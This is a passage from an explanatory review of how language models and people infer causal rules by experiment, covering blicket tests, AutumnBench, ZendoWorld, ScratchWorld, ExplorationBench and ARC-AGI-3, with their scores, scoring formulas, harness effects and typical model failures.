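| Adults | 48 of 51 | 34 of 51 |
| GPT-5 | 24 of 24 | 22 of 24 |
| GPT-5 mini | 23 of 24 | 15 of 24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19 of 24 | 10 of 24 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 24 of 24 | 8 of 24 |
| o4-mini | 18 of 24 | 6 of 24 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 11 of 24 | 1 of 24 |

GPT-5 solved 92% of the trials in which both causes were needed, compared with 67% for adults. Samiei and colleagues emphasise that even strong models generally remain below the "top humans" on this rule, but no model could have beaten that group because it is defined as participants with perfect accuracy. GPT-5's lead is on an easy task, however, since four objects can form only 15 combinations. GPT-5 used about ten tests in the trials it solved, so it may have succeeded by trying most of the combinations.

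Adults used 9.6 tests on average when both causes were needed to light up the machine, compared with 6.4 when either was enough. Samiei and colleagues attribute this to the greater ambiguity of rules that require both causes. However, swapping the objects on the machine with those off it turns any plan for testing one rule into an equally good plan for the other. If either cause is enough, we can test each object alone, and the machine lights up only for the causes. If both are needed, we can leave out one object at a time, and the machine stays off only when a cause is missing. In both cases, four tests are enough to identify the causes and the rule.

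Neither rule is therefore harder for a solver that considers both equally likely. The difference arises because people tend to test single objects first, which suits the rule they expect. The adults who failed when both causes were needed also seem to have stopped too early. Those who succeeded used 11.2 tests on average, so the others must have used only about six.

People also sometimes drew the wrong conclusion from the right evidence. Another group of adults watched recordings of the first group's tests. When both causes were needed, 45% of the viewers identified the right objects, compared with 69% of those who had chosen the tests.

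### Telling the model which rules are possible

Alderete, Benthall and colleagues (2026), in *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning*, tested agents based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 on tasks with three to five objects. They explained both rules in the prompt. All the agents scored 100% on both rules in every run, so the usual gap disappeared.

The researchers made the task harder by changing the rule without telling the agent. At first, two objects together switched on the machine. After three successes, that combination stopped working and a different object alone switched it on. The basic agent, given only the task description, identified the new rule in 79 of the 81 runs in which it had switched the machine on again after the change. This figure overstates how well it adapted, because it excludes any run in which the agent noticed the change but never got the machine working again. When the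 new rule required three objects together, the basic agent's score on such runs fell to 80%. An agent with software that guided its exploration and alerted it to possible rule changes scored 100%.

All the agents had trouble with an unreliable machine. The right pair of objects switched it on only 70% of the time, and the agents solved 73% to 77% of these tasks. An agent that tests the right pair once and trusts the result will wrongly reject it 30% of the time. If it tests the pair three times and rejects it only when every test fails, this falls to 2.7%, so some of the agents' errors may come from not repeating tests often enough. The prompt did not mention that the machine might be unreliable.

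### Learning a causal world from training text

Blicket tests give all the evidence in the prompt, whereas *Revisiting Causal Reasoning in Language Models through Controlled Synthetic Worlds* (ICLR 2026) put it in the training data. The researchers generated an artificial world from a structural causal model, in which every variable is true or false and the causal graph is known. They turned observations from this world into text and fine-tuned language models on it. The models then had to make simple predictions and answer questions about associations and interventions.

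The fine-tuned models learned individual mechanisms. In a world where an alarm opens a valve and the open valve fills a tank, for example, the mechanisms would be the link from the alarm to the valve and the link from the valve to the tank. The models also handled shifted distributions if their training had included some examples from them. But they had difficulty combining mechanisms into new chains, such as from the alarm to the tank. They also had difficulty with scenarios that had a new structure and with transferring what they had learned from one type of question to another. The study concludes that the models store local causal information without forming an accurate causal model of the whole world.

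Zhao and colleagues found something similar with two operations on strings of letters. The models knew each operation but failed on a new sequence. In both studies, the models had to use knowledge stored in their weights. A model might fail to combine two facts from separate training texts but succeed when both are in its prompt. The study's conclusion therefore applies more to what models learn in training than to what they can infer from a few examples. Researchers could check this by putting the relevant training texts in the prompt.

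### Poor inference or a poor prior?

A model that fails when both causes are needed may be unable to draw causal conclusions from evidence, or it may reason well but start out nearly certain that one cause is enough. These two explanations predict different results when the evidence is decisive.

Suppose a solver gives the rule that needs both causes a probability of only 5%, and each of two objects is a cause with probability 1/2. If the solver updates correctly, its belief changes like this:

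| Trial | Probability that both causes are needed |
|---|---|
| before any trial | 5% |
| A and B together: on | 1.7% |
| A alone: off | 5% |
| B alone: off | 100% |

The prior mostly determines a solver's answer through the first two trials, but the third trial makes it irrelevant. A solver that reasons well will therefore get the right answer after the third trial, however skewed its prior is, unless it gives the correct rule zero probability. A solver that still gets the answer wrong either can't draw the inference or never considered the correct rule. Telling it about both rules separates these possibilities, because only a solver that hadn't considered the correct rule should then improve.

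Most of the evidence suggests that recent models fail because of a poor prior rather than an inability to infer causes. DeepSeek-Reasoner solved every trial when one cause was enough but only a third when both were needed, even though the two problems are mirror images. A model that couldn't infer causes would have failed at both. GX-Chen and colleagues removed the gap by widening the range of rules, which also suggests a poor prior. Claude Sonnet 4.5's perfect scores when the prompt described both rules fit this explanation too, but Alderete and colleagues didn't test the model without that description, and it might have succeeded anyway.

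Models also seem able to calculate the probabilities of causes when they are given the causal structure. *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* compared more than 20 language models with people on problems in which two causes can produce the same effect. Learning that one cause is present should make the other less likely, as when B's probability falls from 2/3 to 1/2 in the blicket example, but people typically lower their estimate too little. Most of the models did not show this bias. So models don't share every human bias in causal reasoning, and their preference for rules with one sufficient cause may be a more specific tendency.

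A third explanation is that models choose uninformative tests. If A and B together have switched on the machine, adding C will leave it on under either rule, while testing A alone could reveal that both are needed. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied this habit with a game in which models had to discover a hidden rule about three numbers. The models often proposed examples that fitted their current guess instead of trying to disprove it. Prompts that encouraged them to consider opposites or alternatives raised the average success rate of models that reason before answering from 42% to 56%. Jhaveri and colleagues then fine-tuned models to do this without the prompts, and these models also did better on the blicket test.

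Poor testing and a poor prior are hard to tell apart when a model chooses its own tests, because a model that is confident in its guess may not test alternatives. Researchers can avoid this by giving every model the same decisive trials. *Towards Understanding How Machines Can Learn Causal Overhypotheses* (2022) used a design that could be adapted to do this. It described a striped machine that needed two blickets and a dotted one that needed only one, followed by a question about a new machine. The examples made clear which rule each of the first two machines followed in only half of the conditions. If a current model failed only when the examples left the rules unclear, the cause would be its prior. If it failed in both cases despite decisive trials of the new machine, the cause would be its inference.

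Two other designs test the abilities separately. *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed* (2025) trains models to calculate probabilities from causal graphs, so they don't have to discover the structure. *ReplaySCM* (2026) has models infer the mechanisms from the results of interventions and write them in a form a computer can run. A program can then apply the mechanisms without error, as in Qiu and colleagues' experiment, so a wrong prediction means the model inferred the wrong mechanism.

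## What changes when the system must gather its own evidence?

In most few-shot tests, someone who knows the rule picks the demonstrations and tries to leave only one reasonable answer. A system that gathers its own evidence must instead decide what to try, work out what each result means and judge when it has seen enough. Mistakes also compound, because a wrong idea leads the system to choose tests that don't reveal the error.

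### Which row should the solver try?

Suppose the solver of the row puzzle can enter any row and see the output. It has seen [3,0,0] become [3,3,3] and [5,0,0] become [5,5,5]. It assigns a probability of 1/2 to "fill with the largest number" and 1/4 each to "copy the first cell" and "fill with the sum of the cells". The table shows what each rule predicts for three possible tests, and how often the solver would name the right rule after each one.

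| Row to try | Largest number | First cell | Sum | Chance of naming the right rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [7,0,0] | [7,7,7] | [7,7,7] | [7,7,7] | 50% |
| [0,4,0] | [4,4,4] | [0,0,0] | [4,4,4] | 75% |
| [2,4,0] | [4,4,4] | [2,2,2] | [6,6,6] | 100% |

Every rule on the list predicts the same output for [7,0,0], so testing it won't change the probabilities, even though the output will match the favourite's prediction and may look like support. Testing [2,4,0] can settle the question because the result could prove the favourite wrong.

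A common measure of a test's value is *expected information gain*, the average drop in uncertainty about the rule, measured in bits. The three tests are worth 0, 0.81 and 1.5 bits. When every rule makes a definite prediction, the gain equals the solver's uncertainty about the result, so the best test has the result that is hardest to predict. A yes-or-no test is worth at most one bit, which it reaches when both answers are equally likely. The calculation covers only the rules on the solver's list, so a test can score high without leading to a rule the solver hasn't thought of.

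### Explore first, answer later

AutumnBench's grid worlds grew out of an earlier collection. In *Causal Inductive Synthesis Corpus*, Tavares, Das and colleagues (2020) built interactive worlds by hand around causal ideas from real life. They were inspired by how young children form theories about their surroundings. They introduced Autumn, a language for describing such worlds. An Autumn program lists the objects in a grid and defines what happens when, for example, the player presses a key or clicks on a cell. It can also include chance and variables hidden from the player.

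*Combining Functional and Automata Synthesis to Discover Causal Reactive Programs* (Das, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2023) presents a search method that recovered 27 of the 30 programs in the researchers' own test suite. The method was given recordings of play containing up to hundreds of observations, so it had to explain the evidence but not collect it.

Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries*, made the solver do both. AutumnBench has 43 worlds, including simple arcade games, board games and simulations of plant growth. In one world, the player moves a grey cell around to find hidden treasure, guided by a blue bar that gives a rough reading of the distance to the nearest one. The solver explores each world with no goal or score for as long as it likes, and can reset the world to its starting state at any time. It knows which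 type of question will follow, but not the question itself. There are three types:

- *Masked-frame prediction*: the solver steps through a recording in which part of the grid disappears towards the end, then picks the final contents of that part from six options.
- *Change detection*: one of the world's rules changes during play, and the solver has to name the first step at which the change shows.
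- *Planning*: the solver has to bring part of the grid into a given arrangement without resetting.

The world's rules change only in the change-detection task, where the solver has to notice the change but not adapt to it. Planning gives the solver a new goal in a familiar world. Theorems by Richens and colleagues imply that this takes less causal knowledge than coping with changed mechanisms.

### How good are the scores?

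Warrier and colleagues tested five reasoning models and later added Claude Opus 4.6. The last row of the table is an estimate for a player that acts at random.

| Solver | Change detection | Masked frame | Planning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 19.8% | 44.2% | 55.8% | 39.9% |
| o3 | 22.2% | 27.9% | 32.6% | 27.5% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 9.5% | 30.2% | 34.9% | 25.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 20.3% | 25.6% | 14.0% | 19.9% |
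| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.6% | 25.6% | 20.9% | 19.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 7.7% | 19.5% | 20.9% | 15.7% |
| Random play | 16% | 17% | 40% | 24% |

The planning figure for random play comes from Warrier and colleagues, who let a program press keys and click at random for up to 1,000 steps. The masked-frame figure is the chance of guessing correctly among six options. For change detection, random play triggers the change 80% of the time, and the scoring formula gives about 0.2 points even for a very late answer. A player that always named the last step would therefore earn at least 16%.

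None of the original five models scored more than four points above random play overall. The models may have stopped working on the planning tasks long before 1,000 steps, so some of them probably understood more than their scores suggest. Claude Opus 4.6 did clearly better on masked frames and planning, but not on change detection.

Warrier and colleagues based the human score of 90.2% on the 80th percentile of participants' scores, rather than the average, because some participants made little effort. Twenty people tried each problem online, so on a problem with a right-or-wrong answer, the human score is 100% even if only five of them solved it. Each model had a single attempt. The gap between the models and a typical person must therefore be smaller than the published gap, though we can't tell from the published figures by how much.

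Low scores also don't prove that a solver has failed to learn the rules, because it may know them and still not know what to do. Warrier and colleagues built an agent that could run each world's actual program, and it still did worse than people on all three types of question. It searched for plans of at most ten moves and tried to trigger rule changes with random actions.

### What people did with the reset button

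People reset at least once in every world, while Claude 4 Sonnet did not reset at all in 31 of the 43 worlds. After a reset, people also tended to repeat much of what they had just done. On a scale where 1 means the sequences of actions before and after a reset were identical, people averaged 0.64 and the models between 0.19 and 0.36.

Repeating a sequence with one difference is a controlled experiment. If the outcome changes, the cause is either that difference or chance, and repeating the sequence exactly can show whether chance plays a part.

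In one world, Claude probably mistook a cell's automatic movement for the effect of its own key presses. According to its notes, it pressed the right arrow and saw a blue cell move left. After a few more presses, it concluded that the left arrow moved the cell right and the other three arrows moved it left. When this pattern failed at the edge of the grid, it kept pressing keys. To check whether anything moved by itself, it tried a command for stepping through recordings, saw no effect and concluded that nothing did. Its exploration notes don't record any use of the "do nothing" action, which moves the world forward by one step. In the test recording, the cell moved even when nobody pressed a key.

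Warrier and colleagues also found that models often kept their original rules after noticing that the test contradicted them. This may matter more than how much they explored. People triggered 92.5% of the rules in the worlds' programs at least once, and Claude 4 Sonnet triggered 82.5%, so the rules it never triggered are unlikely to explain most of its failures. Each model tended to score higher in worlds where it had triggered more rules, but the correlations were at most 0.40, and worlds that are easy to explore may also be easier in other ways.

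The link between resets and success is also only a correlation. Nobody has tested whether the models would do better if they had to reset and replay. People waited and watched more often than the models did, but the human version ran in real time, so the software counted every pause as a decision to wait.

### Finding a rule about coloured pieces

AutumnBench, like ARC-AGI-3, presents its worlds to models as grids of symbols. *Playing ZendoWorld* (2026) uses images instead. Its test is based on Zendo, a game in which players discover a secret rule by building arrangements of coloured blocks, wedges and pyramids. The rule might be "an odd number of pieces" or "at least three red pieces and exactly one pyramid".

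The solver starts with one scene that follows the rule and one that breaks it. Each turn then goes as follows:

1. The solver describes a new scene and predicts whether it follows the rule. The software draws the scene and gives the answer.
2. If the prediction was right, the solver may guess the rule.
3. If the guess is wrong, the software shows a scene on which the guess and the true rule disagree.

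The solver wins if it states a rule equivalent to the secret one after seeing at most 30 scenes. The researchers tested four kinds of agent on 28 rules, with five games for each rule. The simplest agent is a prompted vision-language model. A "Bayesian" agent keeps a weighted list of 25 possible rules and picks scenes that should distinguish between them. A program-search agent uses the model to name the objects and properties in the scenes, then searches for a rule built from them. An "oracle" agent has a vision system trained on these scenes and has access to the language in which the rules are written.

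The oracle won 92.1% of its games, and no other agent won more than 35.7%. In a study that used six of the 28 games, the 19 human players won 73.3% of the time.

The researchers also measured how often each solver correctly predicted the answer for its own scenes. Bayesian agents were right 76% to 81% of the time but won at most 27% of their games, while people were right only 54% of the time. *Playing ZendoWorld* concludes that a solver can label scenes correctly without finding the rule. The figures may also reflect how the solvers chose their scenes. A good yes-or-no test has a result that is hard to predict, so a skilled experimenter should be wrong about half the time. A solver that is right 80% of the time may be testing scenes whose answers it mostly knows. The game encourages this, because a solver can guess the rule only after a correct prediction.

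### Perception, experiments or revision?

To measure the effect of *perception*, the researchers replaced the images with exact written descriptions. This table shows the results with GPT-5.6 Terra as the underlying model:

| Agent | Wins with images | Wins with descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted model | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Program search | 35.7% | 54.3% |
| Bayesian | 27.1% | 22.9% |

With Gemma-4-31B, the program-search agent gained 46 points. Some agents therefore lost a large share of their games because they misread images. But even the best of them stayed far below the oracle, which won 96.4% of its games with descriptions. The Bayesian agent improved with only one of the four models tested.

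The agents chose weak *experiments* even when they had exact descriptions. The researchers estimated each scene's information gain from up to 20 of the simplest rules that fitted the evidence so far. The oracle's scenes averaged 0.54 bits and randomly generated scenes averaged 0.39. The program-search agent's scenes averaged about 0.25 bits, and the other two agents' averaged less than 0.2. A yes-or-no test provides about 0.2 bits when the agent is already 97% sure of the answer. The Bayesian agent exactly repeated an earlier scene in more than a quarter of its tests, which can't produce new information in a game without chance.

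This measure uses rules written in the game's own language, which may differ from the rules an agent had in mind. A scene might separate two of the agent's hypotheses but count as worthless because the evidence already rules out both. In that case, the problem is the agent's hypotheses rather than its choice of scene.

The agents also had trouble with *revision*. People's guesses fitted about 90% of the scenes they had already seen, while those of the Bayesian and program-search agents fitted less than 80% for most of the game. A rule that contradicts a known scene can be rejected without a new experiment. For the program-search agent, some of these contradictions probably come from misread images. For the Bayesian agent, the main problem seems to be its list of rules. On the six games that people also played, it solved only the simplest kind of rule, one that counts pieces of a given type.

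We can't tell how many games the agents lost through weak experiments, because a bit of information doesn't correspond to a fixed number of wins. The oracle's success depends on its prior as well as its tests, since it knows which kinds of rules are possible. Language models also did better on blicket tasks when they started with a wider range of rules.

### Computing what a program does next

*SCRATCHWORLD* (Lin, 2026) tests whether models can calculate the consequences of an action, without any exploration. The worlds are projects in Scratch, a programming system for building games and animations from blocks. In one example, the player catches apples in a basket. Pressing the right arrow moves the basket 40 steps, but it can't go past position 240. The basket is at 208 and the score is 7. When the player presses the key, the basket stops at 240 and touches an apple. The apple disappears,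 the score rises to 8, and a penguin changes its costume.

Only six of the 496 values that describe this world have changed, so a model that copies the old state gets 98.8% of the new one right. A model that predicts 248 for the basket would draw a convincing but wrong next frame, and the frame wouldn't show hidden values such as the score. A plausible frame is therefore weak evidence that a model has worked out what the program does.

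Lin counts only predicted changes and requires the right value for each. The score combines the share of predicted changes that are correct with the share of actual changes that the model predicted. Copying scores zero, and running the program scores 100%.

Seven recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, answered without tools. With the program hidden, the best score was 30.0% on small artificial projects, and every model scored zero on real ones. These scores are weak evidence of how well the models reason, because the models saw only the current state and the action. The apple game's state doesn't show that the arrow key moves the basket 40 steps rather than 10, so even a perfect reasoner would often have to guess.

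Showing the program removes this problem, and scores rose to between 41.9% and 55.4%. The remaining errors are failures to follow known rules. The exact figures are uncertain because the test has only 17 items with changes. Lin also gave two models general computer tools, but only with the program hidden. Code execution restored nearly all the lost accuracy in Koplow and colleagues' tests, and it might do the same when the program is shown, since the hard part is then keeping track of many small steps.

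Errors in hidden values also build up over time. After 20 actions, the models got 88% to 95% of the full state right, but only 76% to 88% of the hidden part. In the apple game, ten catches start a new level, so a model that miscounts one catch will predict the wrong level from then on.

In *counterfactual* questions, Lin changed one detail, such as the basket's starting position, and had the models predict the new outcome. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash showed opposite biases. When the outcome changed, Kimi K3 scored 40.4% and DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 19.7%. When the outcome stayed the same, Kimi K3 recognised this in only 37.0% of cases, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash did so in 100%.

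All seven were general-purpose models, so the results don't show what special training could achieve. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes models trained to predict how an environment responds to actions. The larger one scored higher than all 14 models it was compared with, including Claude Opus 4.8. But that comparison used a rubric with five criteria, so it doesn't show whether the model would compute every changed value correctly.

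### What each design isolates

| Test | Who chooses the evidence | What the solver must produce | What the test can separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutumnBench | the solver | a prediction, a detected change or a plan | different uses of the same knowledge |
| ZendoWorld | mostly the solver | the rule itself | misread images, weak tests and guesses that contradict the evidence |
| ScratchWorld | the designer | exact new values | missing rules and failed calculation |

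AutumnBench never requires the solver to state a rule, so researchers can use it to compare people with any kind of AI system. But a low score may come from poor exploration, learning or planning. Giving every solver the same recording of someone else's exploration would remove poor exploration as a cause. ZendoWorld needs a language for its rules, but this lets researchers check every guess against the evidence the solver had at the time. ScratchWorld can show whether a model can apply the rules, but not whether it would have discovered them.

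### Are newer models better at exploring?

AutumnBench's findings about resets describe models from 2025, and *Playing ZendoWorld* ran its GPT models at low reasoning effort. Both sets of results may understate what current models can do. *ExplorationBench* (2026) tested ten newer systems at their highest reasoning settings. In one of its two worlds, the solver must learn an artificial programming language from a manual that is partly wrong. For example, a hidden rule alters every whole number, so a command to print 100 prints 127. The solver writes test programs over four rounds, then attempts 70 new tasks without tools.

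Claude Opus 5's score rose from 3.8% before exploring to 89.0% in the best of three runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol's rose from 11.0% to 88.1%. When systems had the same number of turns but received no results from the environment, none scored above 11.0%, so the gains came from the experiments. Language models can therefore now run useful experiments, at least in text-based worlds, despite claims that they can't.

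*ExplorationBench* had each of ten systems replay the tests from its own best run instead of choosing new ones, and nine scored lower. The paper takes this as evidence that it matters who designs the experiments. However, it compares one replay with the best of three runs in which the system chose its own tests, so we would expect some drop anyway. Samiei and colleagues' blicket study, in which people who only watched others' tests did worse, is better evidence.

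Stronger models still explore unreliably. Claude Opus 5 averaged 73.5% over its three runs, with a low of 49.0%. Kimi K3 scored 79.0% in one run and 5.7% in another with the same budget. When scores vary this much, one attempt per problem, as in AutumnBench, can't show whether a model always fails a problem or only sometimes.

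## What did ARC-AGI-3 show about learning an unfamiliar environment?

ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, never tells a solver its task, whereas AutumnBench states the task clearly after the solver has explored a world. An ARC-AGI-3 solver has to discover what counts as winning while it is still finding out what its actions do, and its score depends on how few actions it needs.

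### Games without instructions

Each environment is a turn-based game on a grid of 64 × 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the solver can press one of five keys, undo its last move or click on a cell. Nothing happens between turns, so quick reactions don't help. *ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation's report on the test, lists four abilities the games require: exploring, modelling how the game responds, choosing a goal, and planning how to reach it.

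Each game has at least six levels. The first is an easy tutorial, and later levels add mechanics that the solver must combine with the earlier ones. In the game ar25, for example, movements are mirrored, and the second level introduces a mirror axis that the player can move.

The games rely on the same core knowledge as the earlier ARC puzzles, plus simple physics such as gravity and bouncing. They contain no letters, numbers or familiar symbols, and they don't use green to mean "go". The designers also checked that the games were distinct. They considered two games too similar if one program could play both and was no more than half as long as two separate programs. They simulated random play too, and aimed for levels that it would win at most once in 10,000 tries. Tutorial levels can be easier, and random play wins the first level of the game ls20 once in 355 tries.

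The foundation published 25 games. It uses 55 semi-private games to test commercial models on their developers' servers, and 55 fully private ones for its contest. The hidden games are harder than the public ones and mostly use different mechanics. The foundation never reports scores on the public games on its official leaderboard, because anyone who has seen a game can write software that wins it. To demonstrate this, it released a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human solutions.

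### How the score counts actions

The measure is Relative Human Action Efficiency. If the human baseline for a level is *h* actions and an AI system needs *a*, the system's score for that level is

*S* = [min(1.15, *h* / *a*)]².

Suppose the baseline is 20 actions. A system that takes 25 actions scores (20/25)² = 64%, and one that takes 40 actions scores 25%. A system that finds a shortcut and takes only two actions has a ratio of 20/2 = 10, which the formula caps at 1.15, so it scores 132%. The report's text gives the maximum score as 115%, which contradicts the formula. Only moves in the game count as actions, so thinking, taking notes and running programs don't lower the score.

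Later levels count for more. In a six-level game, level 1 has a weight of 1/21 and level 6 a weight of 6/21. A game's score can't exceed the combined weight of the levels the system completed, so high efficiency on early levels can't make up for unfinished ones. But an efficient system can still outscore one that completes more levels. A system that matches the baseline on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores 6/21, or 29%, while one that finishes all six with twice the baseline number of actions scores 25%. To save money, the official test stops a system once it has used five times the human median number of actions on a level.

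The foundation set the human baseline by testing 486 members of the public in San Francisco. It paid them $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they completed, and gave them no instructions on how to play. Ten people tried each game. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among those who completed it, or the higher of the two middle values if an even number did. The designers kept a game only if at least two people had completed all its levels.

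The foundation's statement that people can solve 100% of the games therefore has the same weakness as the human score of 100% on ARC-AGI-2, since no single person needs to have solved them all. The baseline is also demanding, because it leaves out everyone who failed to complete the level. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game logs that the average tester scored 48%. However, the testers' bonus depended on finishing games, not on using fewer actions, so they may have used more actions than necessary. The models aren't told how the test is scored either.

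### From below 1% to 100%

At launch, Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 0.50%, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro at 0.40% and GPT-5.4 at 0.20%. Scores then rose much faster than they had on either earlier ARC test. In the table of official scores below, the standard harness gives every model the same simple interface, while the Provider Adapter uses memory features designed by the model's developer.

| Model | Reported in 2026 | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
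|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November and December | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December | 81.2% | – |

TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported the first perfect score in mid-November, and Faisal gives the December figures. According to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), the foundation had time to test that model only at high reasoning effort, so the model might have scored higher at its maximum setting.

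Some of the improvement may come from practice with similar games. Anthropic has not explained Opus 5's jump, but The Decoder considers targeted data labelling and reinforcement learning plausible causes. As with the earlier ARC tests, developers could also train models on artificial games in the same format, though a model would still have to work out the rules and goal of each hidden game. A leak of the semi-private games is possible, but the foundation considers the risk small.

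### Three ways to misunderstand a game

Before the scores rose, the ARC Prize Foundation studied why models did so badly. Its *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* covers 160 replays of the two models, which had scored 0.43% and 0.18%. The foundation wrote a correct strategy for each public game, had coding agents compare it with the models' reasoning, and checked the findings by hand. The analysis describes three common types of failure.

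The most frequent failure was identifying what an action did without working out how it fitted into the game. In cd82, the player has to turn a container and dip it in paint to reproduce a pattern. Opus 4.7 had identified by its fourth step that one key rotated the container, and by its sixth it had observed another key applying the paint. It never combined the two into a plan, and it scored zero.

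Models also *mistook the games for ones they knew*, such as Tetris, Frogger or Pong. GPT-5.5 treated ls20, a game about key combinations, as Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. The model assumed from a slight visual resemblance that the whole game worked like Breakout, and wasted its actions on moves that made sense only in that game.

A model could also win a level without learning the game. In ka59, Opus 4.7 completed the first level in 37 actions while working from the false assumption that a click teleports the active character. The level was easy enough to win anyway. The second level required matching shapes and pushing them, but Opus kept clicking on the targets to "fill" them. Similarly, the copy rule in the row puzzle fits both demonstrations because they are too easy to show that it is wrong.

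Opus 4.7 tended to settle quickly on a theory and act on it, even when the theory was false, while GPT-5.5 considered more ideas, including correct ones, but rarely turned them into a plan. In ar25, GPT-5.5 recognised the mirror effect, then went on to consider Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi. The foundation describes Opus's problem as "wrong compression" and GPT-5.5's as a failure to compress at all.

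The analysis doesn't count how often each failure occurred. GPT-5.5's explanations also come from a separate test mode, because the model did not return its reasoning in the ordinary runs.

### Astra's shorthand

GPT-6 Astra was much better at turning observations into rules it could use. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes a compact notation that the model made up as it played. In s5i5, a game with parts that extend and retract, the model wrote the plan "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where 8 and 10 identify parts by colour. Other notes record where to click for each operation. Opus 4.7 never made this kind of link between an action and a goal in cd82.

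With the Provider Adapter and maximum reasoning effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Since the baseline is a median, a typical person who completes a level should beat it about half the time. The foundation had predicted that AI systems might solve the games but need far more exploration than people. It now thinks leading models follow an almost all-or-nothing pattern. Once a model has inferred a game's mechanics, it generally plays about as efficiently as people.

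These figures don't show that Astra needed less computation or money. Its best run cost $18,817, or about $342 for each of the 55 games, while the foundation paid its testers about $13 per game attempted. A system can also save actions by simulating many moves before making one. The score measures how much experience of a game a system needs. Like the earlier ARC scores, it doesn't account for what the system already knew.

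In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) welcomes the result as support for his long-held view that AI systems need symbolic world models. But he says the key question is how robust this ability is, and he expects many problems on open-ended, real-world tasks.

### What each harness preserves

A language model has access to material from an earlier request only if the software sends it again. The standard harness provides all the information needed to solve each game, but the model has to select what to preserve in its visible notes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from before earlier moves. When the conversation gets too long, the adapter replaces older material with a summary, a step called *compaction*.

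OpenAI had pointed out this difference in July, after GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8%. OpenAI looked at the model's attempts and found two problems with the official software. The software discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to interpret the game again each turn from a record of its moves and brief notes. It also deleted the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters.

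That limit is tight for these games because each frame has 4,096 cells. Even at one character per cell, only about 42 frames fit. One level of the game vc33 takes about 50 actions, so a model could lose access to the start of a level before finishing it.

OpenAI then ran the public games with retained reasoning and compaction, two settings it also uses in its products. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while it used about a sixth as many output tokens. It completed all six levels of one game in which no leading model had passed the first level on the official leaderboard.

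François Chollet accepted part of the criticism. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that he rejects harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but considers general settings fair if every customer can use them. He acknowledged that using different settings for different companies could make comparisons less equal, but thought this acceptable if testers report the settings and the cost. ARC Prize's testing policy now defines both kinds of harness and labels their results separately.

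The foundation tested GPT-6 Astra with both harnesses at every level of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Reasoning effort affects the score greatly with the standard harness but hardly at all with the Provider Adapter. With the standard harness, the score with no reasoning is twice the score with low reasoning. This is probably because a model without hidden reasoning reasons in its visible reply, which the harness can carry forward, while a model at low effort reasons briefly in hidden text and the result is then lost.

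The last row also suggests that preserving hidden reasoning doesn't explain all of the adapter's gains. With reasoning effort set to none, there should be little or no hidden reasoning to preserve, yet the adapter still raised the score by 61.5 points. Much of that gain probably came from better handling of the long conversation. The foundation could test this by switching on one feature at a time.

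### Did the early scores measure reasoning or memory?

There is a strong case that the early scores mostly measured memory management. The models lost their reasoning after every move, and the human testers would surely have done worse under the same condition, so the two sets of scores are not directly comparable. OpenAI's two settings closed about 70% of the gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and the average human tester on the public games. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning in the Provider Adapter than with maximum reasoning in the standard harness.

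Models from before the launch could do far more when they had access to their own history. A team at Duke University built an agent that searches its game logs and writes Python scripts to analyse them. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists it at 50.2% on the public games in mid-March, when the best models on their own scored below 1% on the hidden games. The hidden games are harder, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

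The foundation defends the minimal interface by arguing that a future general intelligence should be able to solve the games with it. Deciding what to write down is part of the skill, because good notes require knowing which observations matter. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 81.2% with the standard harness, so a model can succeed under these conditions. Preserving a model's thoughts would also preserve its mistakes, such as the false theory about clicking in ka59 that Opus 4.7 carried into the next level.

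GPT-5.5's failures are harder to interpret because the harness may have partly caused its "failure to compress". A model that has to interpret a game from scratch every turn might well consider Tetris on one turn and Pong on the next.

Memory also can't explain all of the progress since March. With retained reasoning and compaction, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% on the easier public games, while GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on the harder hidden games with the same kinds of features. With the standard harness, the two models scored 7.8% and 62.7%. The newer model did much better in both settings, so Constantin's headline is too strong. The foundation also tested OpenClaw, a general agent harness that had memory and could run code. It scored only 5.2% on the public games in May.

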